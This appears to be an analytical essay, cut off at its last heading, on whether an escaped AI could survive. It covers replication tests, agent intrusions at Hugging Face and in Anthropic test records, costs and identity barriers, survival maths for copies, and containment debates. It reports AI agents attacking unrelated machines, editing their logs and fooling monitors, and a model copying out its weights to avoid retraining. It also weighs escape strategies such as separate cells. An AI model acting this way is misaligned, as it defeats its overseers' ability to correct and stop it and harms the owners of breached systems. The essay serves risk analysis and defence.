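AI agents have already done part of this search on the real internet. In one of the intrusions that Anthropic found in its own test records in July 2026, a research model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets instead. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the model broke into one, later recognised that the machine had nothing to do with the test, and stopped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also found a stranger's program on Modal and used it as a base. The agents in both cases needed a way in or a place to run commands, but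 they didn't have to find a machine that could run a large model.

### Would a model try?

In all three replication tests, the researchers told the model to copy itself or spread. Palisade's review of earlier work separates the ability to replicate from the inclination to do so, for which the evidence is mixed. Success on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts by models.

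Other researchers have produced such attempts by pressuring the model. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and pressured to keep a service running. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus in 2024 on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

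Anthropic's three intrusions give some evidence from outside a staged replication test. Virtualization Review reports that the company found no attempt by any of the models to copy itself and no sign that any was pursuing its own goal. The agents at Hugging Face were also trying to pass a test. These models had good reason to break into systems but little reason to copy themselves elsewhere, so their behavior is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it expected its developer to shut it down.

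### Large files and expensive chips

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit a second, a reasonable speed between data centres, and more than 13 hours from a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead. This works only for a model that is already public, and an AI whose developer had kept its weights secret would have to transfer them itself.

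The model also needs chips to run on. Palisade puts the rental price at $1 to $2 an hour for the single processor that runs Qwen3.6-27B, and $5 to $8 for the two that run the larger model. One copy of the small model would cost about $720 to $1,440 a month, which a modest income from freelance work or theft could cover. A thousand copies would cost around $1 million a month.

As Guan and colleagues emphasise, a worm that steals its computing power does not have to pay for it. However, only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable graphics processors. Smaller models could run on more machines, but judging by the television boxes, they would still be painfully slow on very cheap hardware.

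An agent could also replicate without copying its model's weights, as the essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes. The agent could copy only its instructions and memory, which are small files, and the copy could use a model hosted by someone else, though this would expose the copy to the model's provider. The essay also discusses Moltbunker, a project that offered agents somewhere to run outside any person's direct control. It concludes that the project was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

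### Accounts that need a person

Renting a computer normally requires an account. A cloud company may accept an email address and a payment card for a small machine, but ask for identity documents or a registered company before renting out many expensive processors. An AI would have to use a real person's identity, invent one, or persuade someone to act for it.

RepliBench is the only one of the four projects that tested this, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, including at producing the images and documents that an identity check might require, but identity-checking firms have also had time to adapt. A current test might well give a different result. The 2026 experiments can't show whether it would, because no agent in them had to open an account or earn money.

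North Korea's remote-worker scheme gives some idea of how hard it can be to fake an identity and location, even for skilled people with government support. North Korean programmers applied for remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities, claiming to live in the United States. Companies usually send a laptop to a remote employee's home, so the programmers needed someone at an American address to receive it, plug it in and keep it online while they worked through it from abroad.

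Christina Chapman did this from her house in Arizona. The US Justice Department said in July 2025 that she had helped the workers get jobs at more than 300 companies, using 68 stolen identities, and that the scheme had brought in more than $17 million. Agents found more than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Investigators could not reach the workers, but they could find Chapman and the laptops at a street address. An AI that hired someone to pass an identity check or look after hardware would face the same problem, because its helper could be traced, arrested and questioned, even if they had no idea that their employer was an AI. Still, Chapman lasted about three years in that role, and the scheme earned a lot of money before it was stopped.

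Cloud computing also removes much of the need for such helpers. The cloud company's staff install the processors and replace broken ones without knowing who the customer is. An AI that rented everything would need people mainly to get past checks on its account, whereas one that wanted its own machines would need a building, electricity and someone on site.

### Payments designed for software

Companies have started to build payment systems for AI agents because an agent is not very useful if it has to stop and ask a person to fill in a card form. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced one called x402 in May 2025. A program requests a paid service from a website, the site replies with a price, the program sends the money, usually in a stablecoin such as USDC, and the site provides the service. The program needs a cryptocurrency wallet but not an account with the seller.

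For an AI without a legal identity, this could remove one of the obstacles that RepliBench measured. The AI might buy data, access to a model or a small amount of computing without giving a name. The obstacle remains wherever the seller checks identity, and companies that rent out expensive processors have good reasons to do so, such as fraud and sanctions law. The AI would also have to get the coins. ROME's mining doesn't show that an AI can do this, since ROME's developers mentioned no wallet.

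Investigators can still trace such payments, and USDC's issuer can freeze them, as in the Binance case. An agent that paid separately for each small service would also leave many more ledger entries than a customer who paid one monthly bill.

Some of these systems still require a person to authorise payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a digital mandate for what the agent may buy, so that each payment can be traced to whoever authorised it. A rogue AI could use such a system only by stealing or abusing somebody's authorisation, and that person might notice the payment on their next statement. How much agent payments help an escaped AI will depend on which kind of system the sellers of computing power adopt.

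### Making a copy and keeping it

A successful test usually ends when the new copy answers a request, but a lasting operation needs that copy to keep running. Palisade stopped its chain after the fourth machine, when the last copy was ready to attack again, and nobody was trying to find the other three.

A population of copies grows if the copies multiply faster than defenders remove them. Suppose the number of copies would double every three days if nobody interfered, which is within the range Zhou and Freeman expect for household devices. Each copy then produces a new one every 4.3 days on average (3 ÷ ln 2). The population shrinks if defenders remove the average copy sooner than that. If they take longer, it grows until it runs out of vulnerable machines.

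Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would be too slow to stop an agent from copying itself. Its agents made each copy in 30 to 60 minutes, though they had easy targets. Intruders could go unnoticed even longer on household devices, because hardly anyone checks a television box for them.

The averages may be misleading, however, because copies with the same weights could all fail for the same reason. A defender who finds one copy could also warn other companies about the weakness that let it in. But Palisade found that its agents set up each copy somewhat differently, which would make the others harder to recognise. Defenders would also have to fix the weakness on each machine they cleaned, or a surviving copy could break in again.

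The Toronto experiment doesn't show how long a worm would survive such a search, because Guan and colleagues installed no active defences on their 33 machines and, for safety reasons, gave the worm no tools or instructions for hiding. A competent security team would probably find that version quickly, but a criminal would have no reason to leave out concealment.

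## What the cases share and what changes when the operator is an AI

The twelve operations below came to light between 2016 and 2026. The times are only roughly comparable because the known starting point differs between cases.

| Operation | What was exposed | By whom | How long it took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay | Founder's name | Police, from a leaked email | Two years from the mistake | Eliminated |
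| DanaBot | Operators' names and accounts | FBI, from copies of the gang's servers | Nearly four years from the first report of the malware | Interrupted |
| EncroChat | Customers' messages | French and Dutch police | About three years from the start of the investigation | Eliminated |
| PlugX worm | Infected machines | Sekoia, which bought the command address | Ten months from the purchase to the first clean-up | Interrupted |
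| Bitfinex theft | Thief's name and keys | US investigators | Nearly six years from the theft | Eliminated |
| Binance theft of October 2026 | The group and many of its wallets | FBI and tracing firms | Two days from the theft | Exposed |
| LockBit | Servers, affiliates, alleged leader | Police, later an unknown hacker | Over four years from the first attacks | Interrupted |
| Addis Ababa intruder | AI session logs and his identity | Owner of a hacked server, with OALABS | About four months from a dated break-in | Interrupted |
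| Bissa scanner | Victims, tools and a username | The DFIR Report | About seven months from the oldest stored data | Exposed |
| GTG-1002 | Instructions to Claude | Anthropic | Up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack | Interrupted |
| ROME | Cryptocurrency mining | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Several training runs | Exposed |
| Hugging Face attack | The agents and their messages | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Four days to lock them out, eleven to identify them | Eliminated |

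In three of the four cases that ended for good, the opponents gained control of whoever or whatever ran the operation. Police arrested the men behind AlphaBay and the Bitfinex theft, and the Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's own computers. In the fourth, EncroChat's operators shut it down once they knew that the police had infiltrated it. In the interrupted cases, the opponents took servers or accounts, but the people who could rebuild the operation stayed free.

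An interruption to an AI agent's operation can be mistaken for its end. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem when it cleared its agents' first message board, but the agents soon replaced it. The later shutdown left the main model "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted", according to Fortune (2026). The attack is therefore over, but OpenAI could run the model again.

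### Common causes

Four causes recur, and most of the cases involve more than one of them.

**Records persist.** AlphaBay corrected its welcome email, but copies of the original remained in other people's mailboxes. Investigators still depend on someone having had a reason to save the record. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that many victims of cybercrime lack the logs needed for a prosecution, and that in countries that do not require data retention, evidence can disappear before investigators ask for it. The operators in the table either were unlucky that records survived or had created the need for those records themselves. For example, DanaBot's affiliates paid to have stolen data stored, and AI agents write notes because they cannot continue a long job without them.

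**Assets are linked.** An exposed server does limited harm to an operator if nothing connects it to his other assets. Usually something does, because the operator has reused a name, computer or payment address. This is partly laziness, but a criminal who sells a service also has a commercial reason to keep his name, since customers will not pay a premium to a stranger. The name "Onix" was valuable to DanaBot's salesman because people on the forums had dealt with Onix before.

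**Operations depend on other parties.** Hosting companies, phone suppliers, stablecoin issuers and model providers can all watch a customer or cut one off, and the police can compel or infiltrate them. Ken Bagnall, who runs the security company Silent Push, told TechTarget that attackers consider how difficult prosecution would be when they choose targets and methods. Attackers can also choose suppliers that cooperate less with the police, but they still depend on those suppliers.

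**Operations tend to outgrow their precautions.** A larger operation has more machines and helpers to protect, and police have more reason to pursue it. AI agents make this problem worse for a lone operator, who can now attack dozens of companies without hiring anyone to look after the servers.

### Only failures become known

All twelve operations failed at secrecy in some way, since one that stayed completely secret could not have been included in the table. The cases are therefore useful for studying how secrecy breaks down, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

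The distortion can be large. Suppose 900 of 1,000 operators are careful and have a 1% chance of exposure, while the other 100 are careless and have a 50% chance. On average, nine careful and 50 careless operators would be exposed. Someone who studied only those 59 would find that about 85% were careless and might conclude that most cybercriminals are careless, even though 90% of the 1,000 operators are careful. Nobody knows the real numbers.

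Police statistics give some idea of how many people get away with cybercrime, though the best-known estimate is now dated. *To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the American think tank Third Way, compared at most 927 arrests in 2016 with 298,728 complaints to the FBI, a rate of 0.31%. Assuming that only one victim in six reports the crime, the paper put the true rate nearer 0.05%. The calculation compared arrests for hacking with complaints about all sorts of internet crime. Counting only the 193,700 complaints that the paper considered serious attempts at a breach would have given a rate of 0.48%.

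There seems to be no current American equivalent. *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2026), the FBI director's budget testimony to the Senate, reports 34,000 arrests for violent crime in 2025 and over a million complaints of internet crime, but does not give the number of arrests for internet crime.

European figures are newer, but each country counts something different. The table draws on the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, the German federal police's (BKA) annual *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, and the Spanish government's (La Moncloa) summary *In 2025, cybercrime accounted for almost 20% of all crime in Spain* (2026).

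| Place and period | Recorded crimes | What counts as success | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | 55,576 computer misuse offences | A charge or summons | 0.11% | Home Office |
| Germany, 2025, culprit inside the country | 126,034 cybercrimes | Police know a suspect's real identity | 31.4% | BKA |
| Germany, 2025, culprit abroad or location unknown | 207,888 cybercrimes | Police know a suspect's real identity | 2.0% | BKA |
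| Spain, 2025 | 488,426 cybercrimes, 88% of them fraud | Police solve the case | 14.6% | La Moncloa |

The British figure is the closest to Third Way's, because it covers hacking and requires police to act against somebody. It rests on just 61 charges, or about one for every 900 offences, compared with 147 charges, or about one for every 280, the year before. Some of the charges concern offences from earlier years, and London's police sent in incomplete data, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. No newer figure is available, because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out cybercrime, as the police were changing their reporting system.

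However, charges undercount the suspects whom police identify. In the same year, British police closed 916 computer misuse cases, fifteen for every charge, in which they had identified a suspect but lacked the evidence or the victim's support to go further. Those suspects were exposed, at least to the police, but probably carried on with their lives.

The two German rates are an imperfect measure of how well a border protects a criminal, because the comparison is partly circular. A case counts as foreign if the police do not know where the culprit was, which the BKA says is true of the great majority of foreign cases, and when the police cannot locate a culprit, they usually cannot identify him either. The border also matters, since the BKA notes that legal obstacles and uncooperative governments can stop investigators from identifying a suspect even when they have promising leads.

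Germany also counts cases of running a criminal marketplace online, as AlphaBay's founder did. Police solved about 23 of 93 such cases in 2025 (24.7%). The sample is small and the rate had doubled in a year, but the figure is consistent with the idea that a large, visible operation attracts investigators who would ignore a small one.

All these rates are per crime, and one criminal may commit thousands. If each offence carried an independent 0.11% chance of a charge, someone who committed 1,000 of them would have a 67% chance of at least one charge (1 − 0.9989¹⁰⁰⁰). A low rate per crime can therefore add up to a fairly high risk over a career. But the chances are not independent. According to TechTarget, recent convictions have mostly been of affiliates and middle-ranking members, and every significant one involved a defendant in a country that cooperated with the United States. A gang leader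 in Moscow could therefore commit another thousand offences without much increasing his risk of conviction.

The AI cases are also biased toward operations that were discovered quickly, because they all date from 2025 and 2026. An operation that takes four years to unravel could not be among them yet. The AI cases came to light within days or months, while several of the human ones took years, but this doesn't show that AI agents get caught sooner. If DanaBot had started in January 2025 and its secrets had lasted as long as they actually did, the FBI would not name its salesman until late 2028.

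Unreported crime widens the gap further, and the BKA considers it far more common in cybercrime than in crime generally. A rogue AI that rented a server and paid its bills might have no victim to report it.

### A person and an AI compared

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of AI it calls a HACCA. Such an AI would lack some of the weaknesses that exposed the human operators, but it would have others of its own.

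The most important difference is that an AI operator has no body, so it can't be arrested. Arresting a person stops him from working and frightens some others. It may also give investigators his laptop and his cooperation, as it did with the Bitfinex thief. Seizing a machine that runs an AI stops only the copy on that machine.

A captured copy could still be very useful. A gang member knows his own part of the business and may refuse to talk, whereas a copy of a model has the same weights as the copies still at large. Investigators can run it in invented situations as often as they like to see what it does, and reset it if an approach fails. It might lie to them, or behave differently if it realised it was being tested, and the weights alone would not reveal which servers the other copies had rented. But they would reveal habits, and most of the intruders in the table were caught through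 theirs.

An AI also has no personal past to expose it, such as an old forum post under its real name. It presumably has no vanity either. LockBit's leader offered $10 million to anybody who could identify him, DanaBot's salesman kept an old messaging number of the kind that marks seniority among criminals, and the founder of AlphaBay bought a Lamborghini. An AI has no obvious reason to do any of this. But training can leave habits that are just as revealing. The agents that Wiz tracked gave themselves away by how they named things and numbered their tasks, even though these habits did not help them.

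Unlike a human criminal, an AI operator can be copied. A gang that loses its only good programmer may take months to find another, but an AI that loses a copy can start a new one wherever it has the weights and a suitable machine.

Needing that machine is a weakness, because a person needs no separate hardware to think. A hacker who gets nervous can stop hacking and work in a shop for a year. An AI can also lie low, and more cheaply, since a file on a disk costs almost nothing to keep. But while it is only a file, it cannot notice that investigators are getting close or move somewhere safer, and something else has to start it again. To do anything, it needs processors, which somebody owns and somebody pays for.

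An AI that expected to be caught could try to tamper with its own logs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Hugging Face agents found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" theirs. But tampering works best on records the agent controls, and the records that exposed people were mostly on somebody else's computer.

Speed lets an AI finish before anyone reacts, but if each action carries some risk of exposure, working faster also makes that risk add up sooner. Suppose each of the roughly 17,600 actions recorded in four and a half days of the Hugging Face attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance of alerting a defender. The chance of at least one alert would be 16%. A person who took 50 actions a day would take almost a year to reach the same risk.

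### How the risks add up

The examples from here on use invented numbers. They show which assumptions matter, but they cannot predict how long a rogue AI would last.

Suppose a group, human or AI, relies on its computers, its money and its communications, and each has a 1% chance per week of an exposure that ends the group. To last a year, the group has to survive 3 × 52 = 156 of these risks, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%.

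An exposure has to do a lot of damage before it finishes a group. LockBit survived three, so for a group like that, a 1% weekly risk of an exposure that finishes the group would mean a considerably higher weekly risk of exposures of any kind.

The result depends heavily on whether the assets are linked. The 21% figure assumes that the group fails as soon as it loses any one of them, which is reasonable if the payment records lead to the server and the server leads to everything else. If the three are instead interchangeable and unconnected, the group survives the year as long as at least one of them does. Each asset has a 59% chance of lasting the year (0.99⁵²), and the chance that all three fail is 0.41³, or about 7%, so the group's chance of survival rises to about 93% with the same weekly risks.

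A group whose assets are linked is less likely to last as it grows. With ten linked assets instead of three, its chance of lasting a year falls from 21% to 0.5% (0.99⁵²⁰).

Now suppose there are twenty separate groups, each with three linked assets. Any one group will probably fail, with a 79% chance, but the chance that all twenty fail is 0.79²⁰, or about 1%. This is discouraging for anyone trying to contain rogue AI, because a burden heavy enough to make most groups fail may still leave one surviving.

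But this calculation treats the groups as independent, and copies of one AI are not. They have the same weights, probably run the same software, and may use the same method to pay for servers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that defenders find a flaw that exposes all twenty groups at once. The chance that at least one survives the year falls to 0.5 × 0.99, or about 50%. Even with a thousand groups, the chance would still be about 50%.

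| Weekly risk to each asset | One group lasts a year | At least one of 20 independent groups lasts | The same 20 with a 50% chance of a fatal shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 21% | 99% | 50% |
| 2% | 4% | 58% | 29% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

How much the shared flaw matters depends heavily on the weekly risk. At 5%, all twenty groups are almost certain to fail even if they are independent, so the flaw hardly matters. At 1% or less, almost nothing except the shared flaw could eliminate them all. For the reasons given above, we cannot tell from police records which row is realistic, and a plausible guess could fall in any of them.

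Copies can also share their level of skill, which has much the same effect as a shared flaw. Suppose an operator is equally likely to be careful, with a weekly risk of 0.1% per asset, or careless, with a risk of 5%. Of twenty unrelated gangs, some will be careful, and at least one of those will almost certainly last the year. Twenty groups run by copies of one AI are either all careful or all careless, so the chance that any of them lasts the year is about 50%.

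Real copies would be somewhere between independent and identical. They would meet different circumstances, and Palisade's agents set up their copies in somewhat different ways. An AI could spread its risk further by relying on several different models, but a group running on a different model would not be a copy of that AI and might have different goals.

### When copies replace one another

The twenty groups above only decrease in number. If surviving copies can make new ones, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than defenders remove them.

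Suppose each copy produces new copies at an average rate *b*, and defenders remove it at an average rate *d*. Let *q* be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out. One of two things happens to the copy first:

- Defenders remove it, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*). Its line is finished.
- It makes a copy, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). There are now two lines, and both have to die out, which has a probability of *q*².

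Putting these together gives *q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*). The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*, and the smaller one is correct. If copying is faster than removal, a single line dies out with probability *d*/*b*, and the lines from *n* independent copies all die out with probability (*d*/*b*)ⁿ. If *d* is at least as large as *b*, all the lines are certain to die out.

Suppose a copy makes a new one every ten days on average and lasts twenty days before defenders remove it, so that *d*/*b* is 0.5. A single escaped copy then has a 50% chance of dying out, while the chance that ten copies all die out is 0.1%. Defenders therefore gain a great deal by acting early, when there are so few copies that they may still die out by chance. If defenders could remove nine of the ten at once, the chance would return to 50%.

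They can also try to work faster. If they cut the average life of a copy from twenty days to eleven, *d*/*b* rises to about 0.91 and ten copies have a 39% chance of dying out. If the average life falls below ten days, extinction is certain.

Even if the copies are certain to die out eventually, it can take a long time. If each copy makes one new copy a week and defenders remove copies at the same rate, a population of twenty has about a 32% chance of surviving for a year. If defenders remove copies 50% faster, even a population of a thousand has a 95% chance of being gone within 18 weeks.

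The formula also assumes that defenders find copies one at a time, but a flaw shared by many copies could let defenders find them together. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary removals, defenders have a 5% chance each month of discovering a flaw that lets them remove every copy at once. The population then has at most a 54% chance of lasting a year (0.95¹²) and at most a 5% chance of lasting five years, however fast it copies itself.

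This holds only if the discovery removes every copy. If it removes 99% of 10,000 copies, a hundred remain, and with *d*/*b* back at 0.5 they are practically certain to recover. A clean-up can easily fall short, as it did with PlugX, where the command that removed the worm from a computer left it on the USB drives. To eliminate the remaining copies, defenders would have to keep removing them faster than new ones were made.

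## Does the burden contain a rogue AI?

An escaped AI would have to hide, pay for computers and keep its copies in touch, and experts disagree about how much this would hold it back. Some cybersecurity specialists think the cost of computing gives defenders a way to limit such an AI that they never had with ordinary malware. Others expect better models to overcome these difficulties before long. A more cautious view is that the burden gives defenders time and warning, but that they could easily waste both.

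### The cost of computing as a leash

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity professionals, says groups of AI agents are subject to "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." An ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run because other people own the infected devices and pay for their electricity. A group of agents also needs a model and processors to run it on. Lee reasons that if the model is commercial, its provider can watch the agents and cut them off. If the model is open-weight, no provider can do this, but the attackers have to pay for the computing.

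Matt Tait, a former employee of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a stronger claim about the most capable models. He wrote that these models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in data centres, so there was "a zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves out and running in the wild. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) contrasts this with a claim by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Coxon said that people could not unplug such a model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers.

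The best evidence that the burden restrains rogue AIs comes from the evaluation group METR, which examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents that keep operating when no person has allowed it or knows about it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' agents could plausibly have set up a very small one and may have had a motive for doing so. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could do days or weeks of expert programming when the results were easy to check, but they were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent, the skills that operational security needs most.

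METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any of the cooperating companies could have left the exercise without the public knowing, and that they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think important, but it stands by its conclusions.

One problem with relying on this constraint is that METR was mainly judging whether a company could find and stop agents it was in a position to investigate. A company has much less power over a copy of its model on a stranger's computer. Monitoring can also fail inside a company. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read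 the researcher's notes, so the result depends on whether a model has to write its plans where somebody can see them.

Another weakness in Tait's argument is that cloud companies rent out the machines he describes. In a 2024 online discussion about rogue AI, one participant estimated that a very large model, with 10 terabytes of weights, could probably run on 20 rented machines with eight processors each, though the connection between them would be close to its limit. Palisade's prices for the larger model in its replication tests work out to $2.50 to $4 an hour per processor, or about $290,000 to $460,000 a month for all 160. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, but an AI that started with nothing would struggle to.

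Lee's comparison also seems to assume that every machine in the botnet would run a model. An AI could instead operate an ordinary botnet, as people do. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that four botnets American, German and Canadian authorities acted against in March 2026 had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. Mirai, malware from 2016, infected over 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak. None of these devices ran a language model. The AI would need processors only to run itself, and directing a botnet may not take much computing power. Defenders could still fight the botnet through its command channel, as they have with earlier ones.

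The cost of computing therefore strongly restrains a large group of capable agents that must think constantly, but it restrains a small group directing simple malware much less.

### Amodei's botnet warning

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He reasoned from the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and made sacrifices for one another's success. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He also thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He worried that 6 to 12 months later a swarm of that kind might be able to seize "the entire internet" and hold it with a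 lasting botnet, possibly at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

That window runs from March to September 2027, so no event so far can confirm or refute the warning. The warning is also only a claim that agents could do this, which is weaker than a forecast that they will.

Security professionals were mostly unimpressed. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said it "is not a credible warning", because Amodei did not explain how the agents would break into so many systems, how the botnet would last or how it would escape the police. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify pointed out that the internet runs on many different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover nearly impossible and very expensive. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched". Sabin also notes that the Hugging Face agents were taking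 a hacking test for which OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards.

Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that because Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, its head should not decide how fast everyone goes. This is a good reason to have somebody else write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether the botnet is possible.

Dhamani's objection applies to a takeover of the entire internet, but a much smaller botnet could still be a disaster.

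Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti said that even an imperfect swarm can be dangerous.

Both sides could be right, since an AI can do great damage without surviving for long. A swarm that crippled a major software supplier for two days and then lost its computers would support Madduluri's view, and the burden of secrecy would have done little to prevent the damage. Martin's questions are about survival, and Amodei's essay leaves them largely unanswered.

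### Many separate cells

The 2024 online discussion contains a better answer to Martin than Amodei's. One participant argued that an AI of roughly human ability might survive by running dozens or hundreds of separate cells. If each cell had enough skilled labour to work out its own security, finding one would not expose the rest. Governments have spent heavily trying to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks, and have often failed to do so completely.

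The same participant claimed only that shutting down every cell might be very hard. They thought that the world could keep rogue AIs away from most of the supply of processors, and that survival alone would not enable the AIs to take over or do great damage.

Others replied that a rogue AI would become easier to detect as it ran more copies of itself. They thought its crimes would be hard to stop, but that stopping it from spending the proceeds on computing would be relatively easy. They also expected it to fall behind AI companies, which have far more computing power.

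That last reply holds only while the companies keep developing AI. If governments slowed AI development because it had become dangerous, rogue copies could keep improving themselves and begin to catch up. One participant guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. This is awkward for Amodei's plan, which calls for a slowdown. The objectors answered that governments able to coordinate a slowdown could also coordinate against rogue AIs. They might, but rogue AIs would be harder to stop than AI companies, which have addresses and employees.

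### Time that somebody has to use

On the most cautious view, the burden is useful even if it doesn't stop a rogue AI. An AI that has to rent servers, move money and avoid attention grows more slowly than one that doesn't, and each of these activities gives someone a chance to notice it. But someone also has to act on what they notice. OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious network scan in June 2026 to the right agents but let the test continue.

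*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a serious incident into two steps. Containment stops the system from operating freely by targeting what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation then removes the threat. If the authorities lift containment before they have neutralised the system, dormant copies on scattered devices may start up again. The PlugX malware persisted in a similar way, on a smaller scale, by surviving on USB drives.

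Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. When many automated systems interact badly, an automatic cut-off may be enough, like those that halt trading when the stock market falls. Companies and governments can set these up in advance without much political difficulty. If an AI adapts to each countermeasure, officials would need a planned series of increasingly strong steps and the authority to take them.

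The objection to this view is that people with the power to act may have good reasons to wait. The mildest steps Gruetzemacher lists are closer monitoring and isolating a few machines. The harshest include shutting down the electricity supply, which could threaten people who depend on medical equipment. An official will not order a blackout over some odd server rentals, and the milder steps may no longer work by the time the evidence is overwhelming. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing society for a shutdown, for example by protecting food and medicine supplies, so that ordering one becomes less frightening. That preparation would take years, and the warning signs might appear before it is finished.

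Delay can also help the AI, since a dormant copy may later be able to use cheaper processors.

### How soon anyone can download the same abilities

Lee's argument about hosted models applies to an ability only until an open-weight model also has it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by taking an open model's score and finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the delay was 177 days.

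Other measures mostly give a longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

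| Measure | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

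Developers can train a model on problems like those in a public benchmark, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar tasks. Staying hidden from investigators is unfamiliar to most models, so the relevant delay for a rogue AI may be closer to eight months than three.

Open-weight models are still not far behind closed ones. In October the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was about where the leading closed models had been in March or April 2026, shortly after METR's assessment. METR's judgement is therefore now a rough guide to models that anyone can download. It is only rough because METR tested companies' internal models, which may have been ahead of the public ones, and because hacking skill is not the same as stealth. These downloadable models could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but would struggle to make it robust.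 Unlike with the internal models METR tested, no developer can switch them off.

By the same reasoning, if the abilities Amodei warns about appear in closed models between March and September 2027, downloadable models would have them six or seven months later, between September 2027 and April 2028. The delay could be longer, because Amodei was including unreleased models, and Raschka warns that companies may reach a given score in private well before they publish. The analysts who describe HACCAs extended earlier trends and guessed that such systems would become feasible between 2028 and 2030.

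The gap could also close. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I put little weight on this projection, because AI companies increasingly use their own best models to build the next ones.

Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The ban could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded, and it would not have bound Kimi's Chinese developer.

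### Whether the copies fail together

The argument for separate cells depends on the cells having different weaknesses. As the survival estimates showed, a flaw shared by every cell can matter more than the number of cells. Insurgent cells differ because different people run them, but a hundred cells run by copies of one model may all make the same security mistakes.

Copies can vary their methods, as Palisade's agents did, but a cell that avoids the method that worked best for the others is using a less effective one.

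An AI company could measure how varied its model's choices are by giving the same security problem to a thousand copies and counting the different solutions. If 900 copies chose the same one, defenders would know where to look first. If the copies reached hundreds of different solutions, the argument for separate cells would look much stronger. The test would have to use the model that escaped or a closely related model, and a copy that knew about the test could choose differently.

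### Who might shelter it

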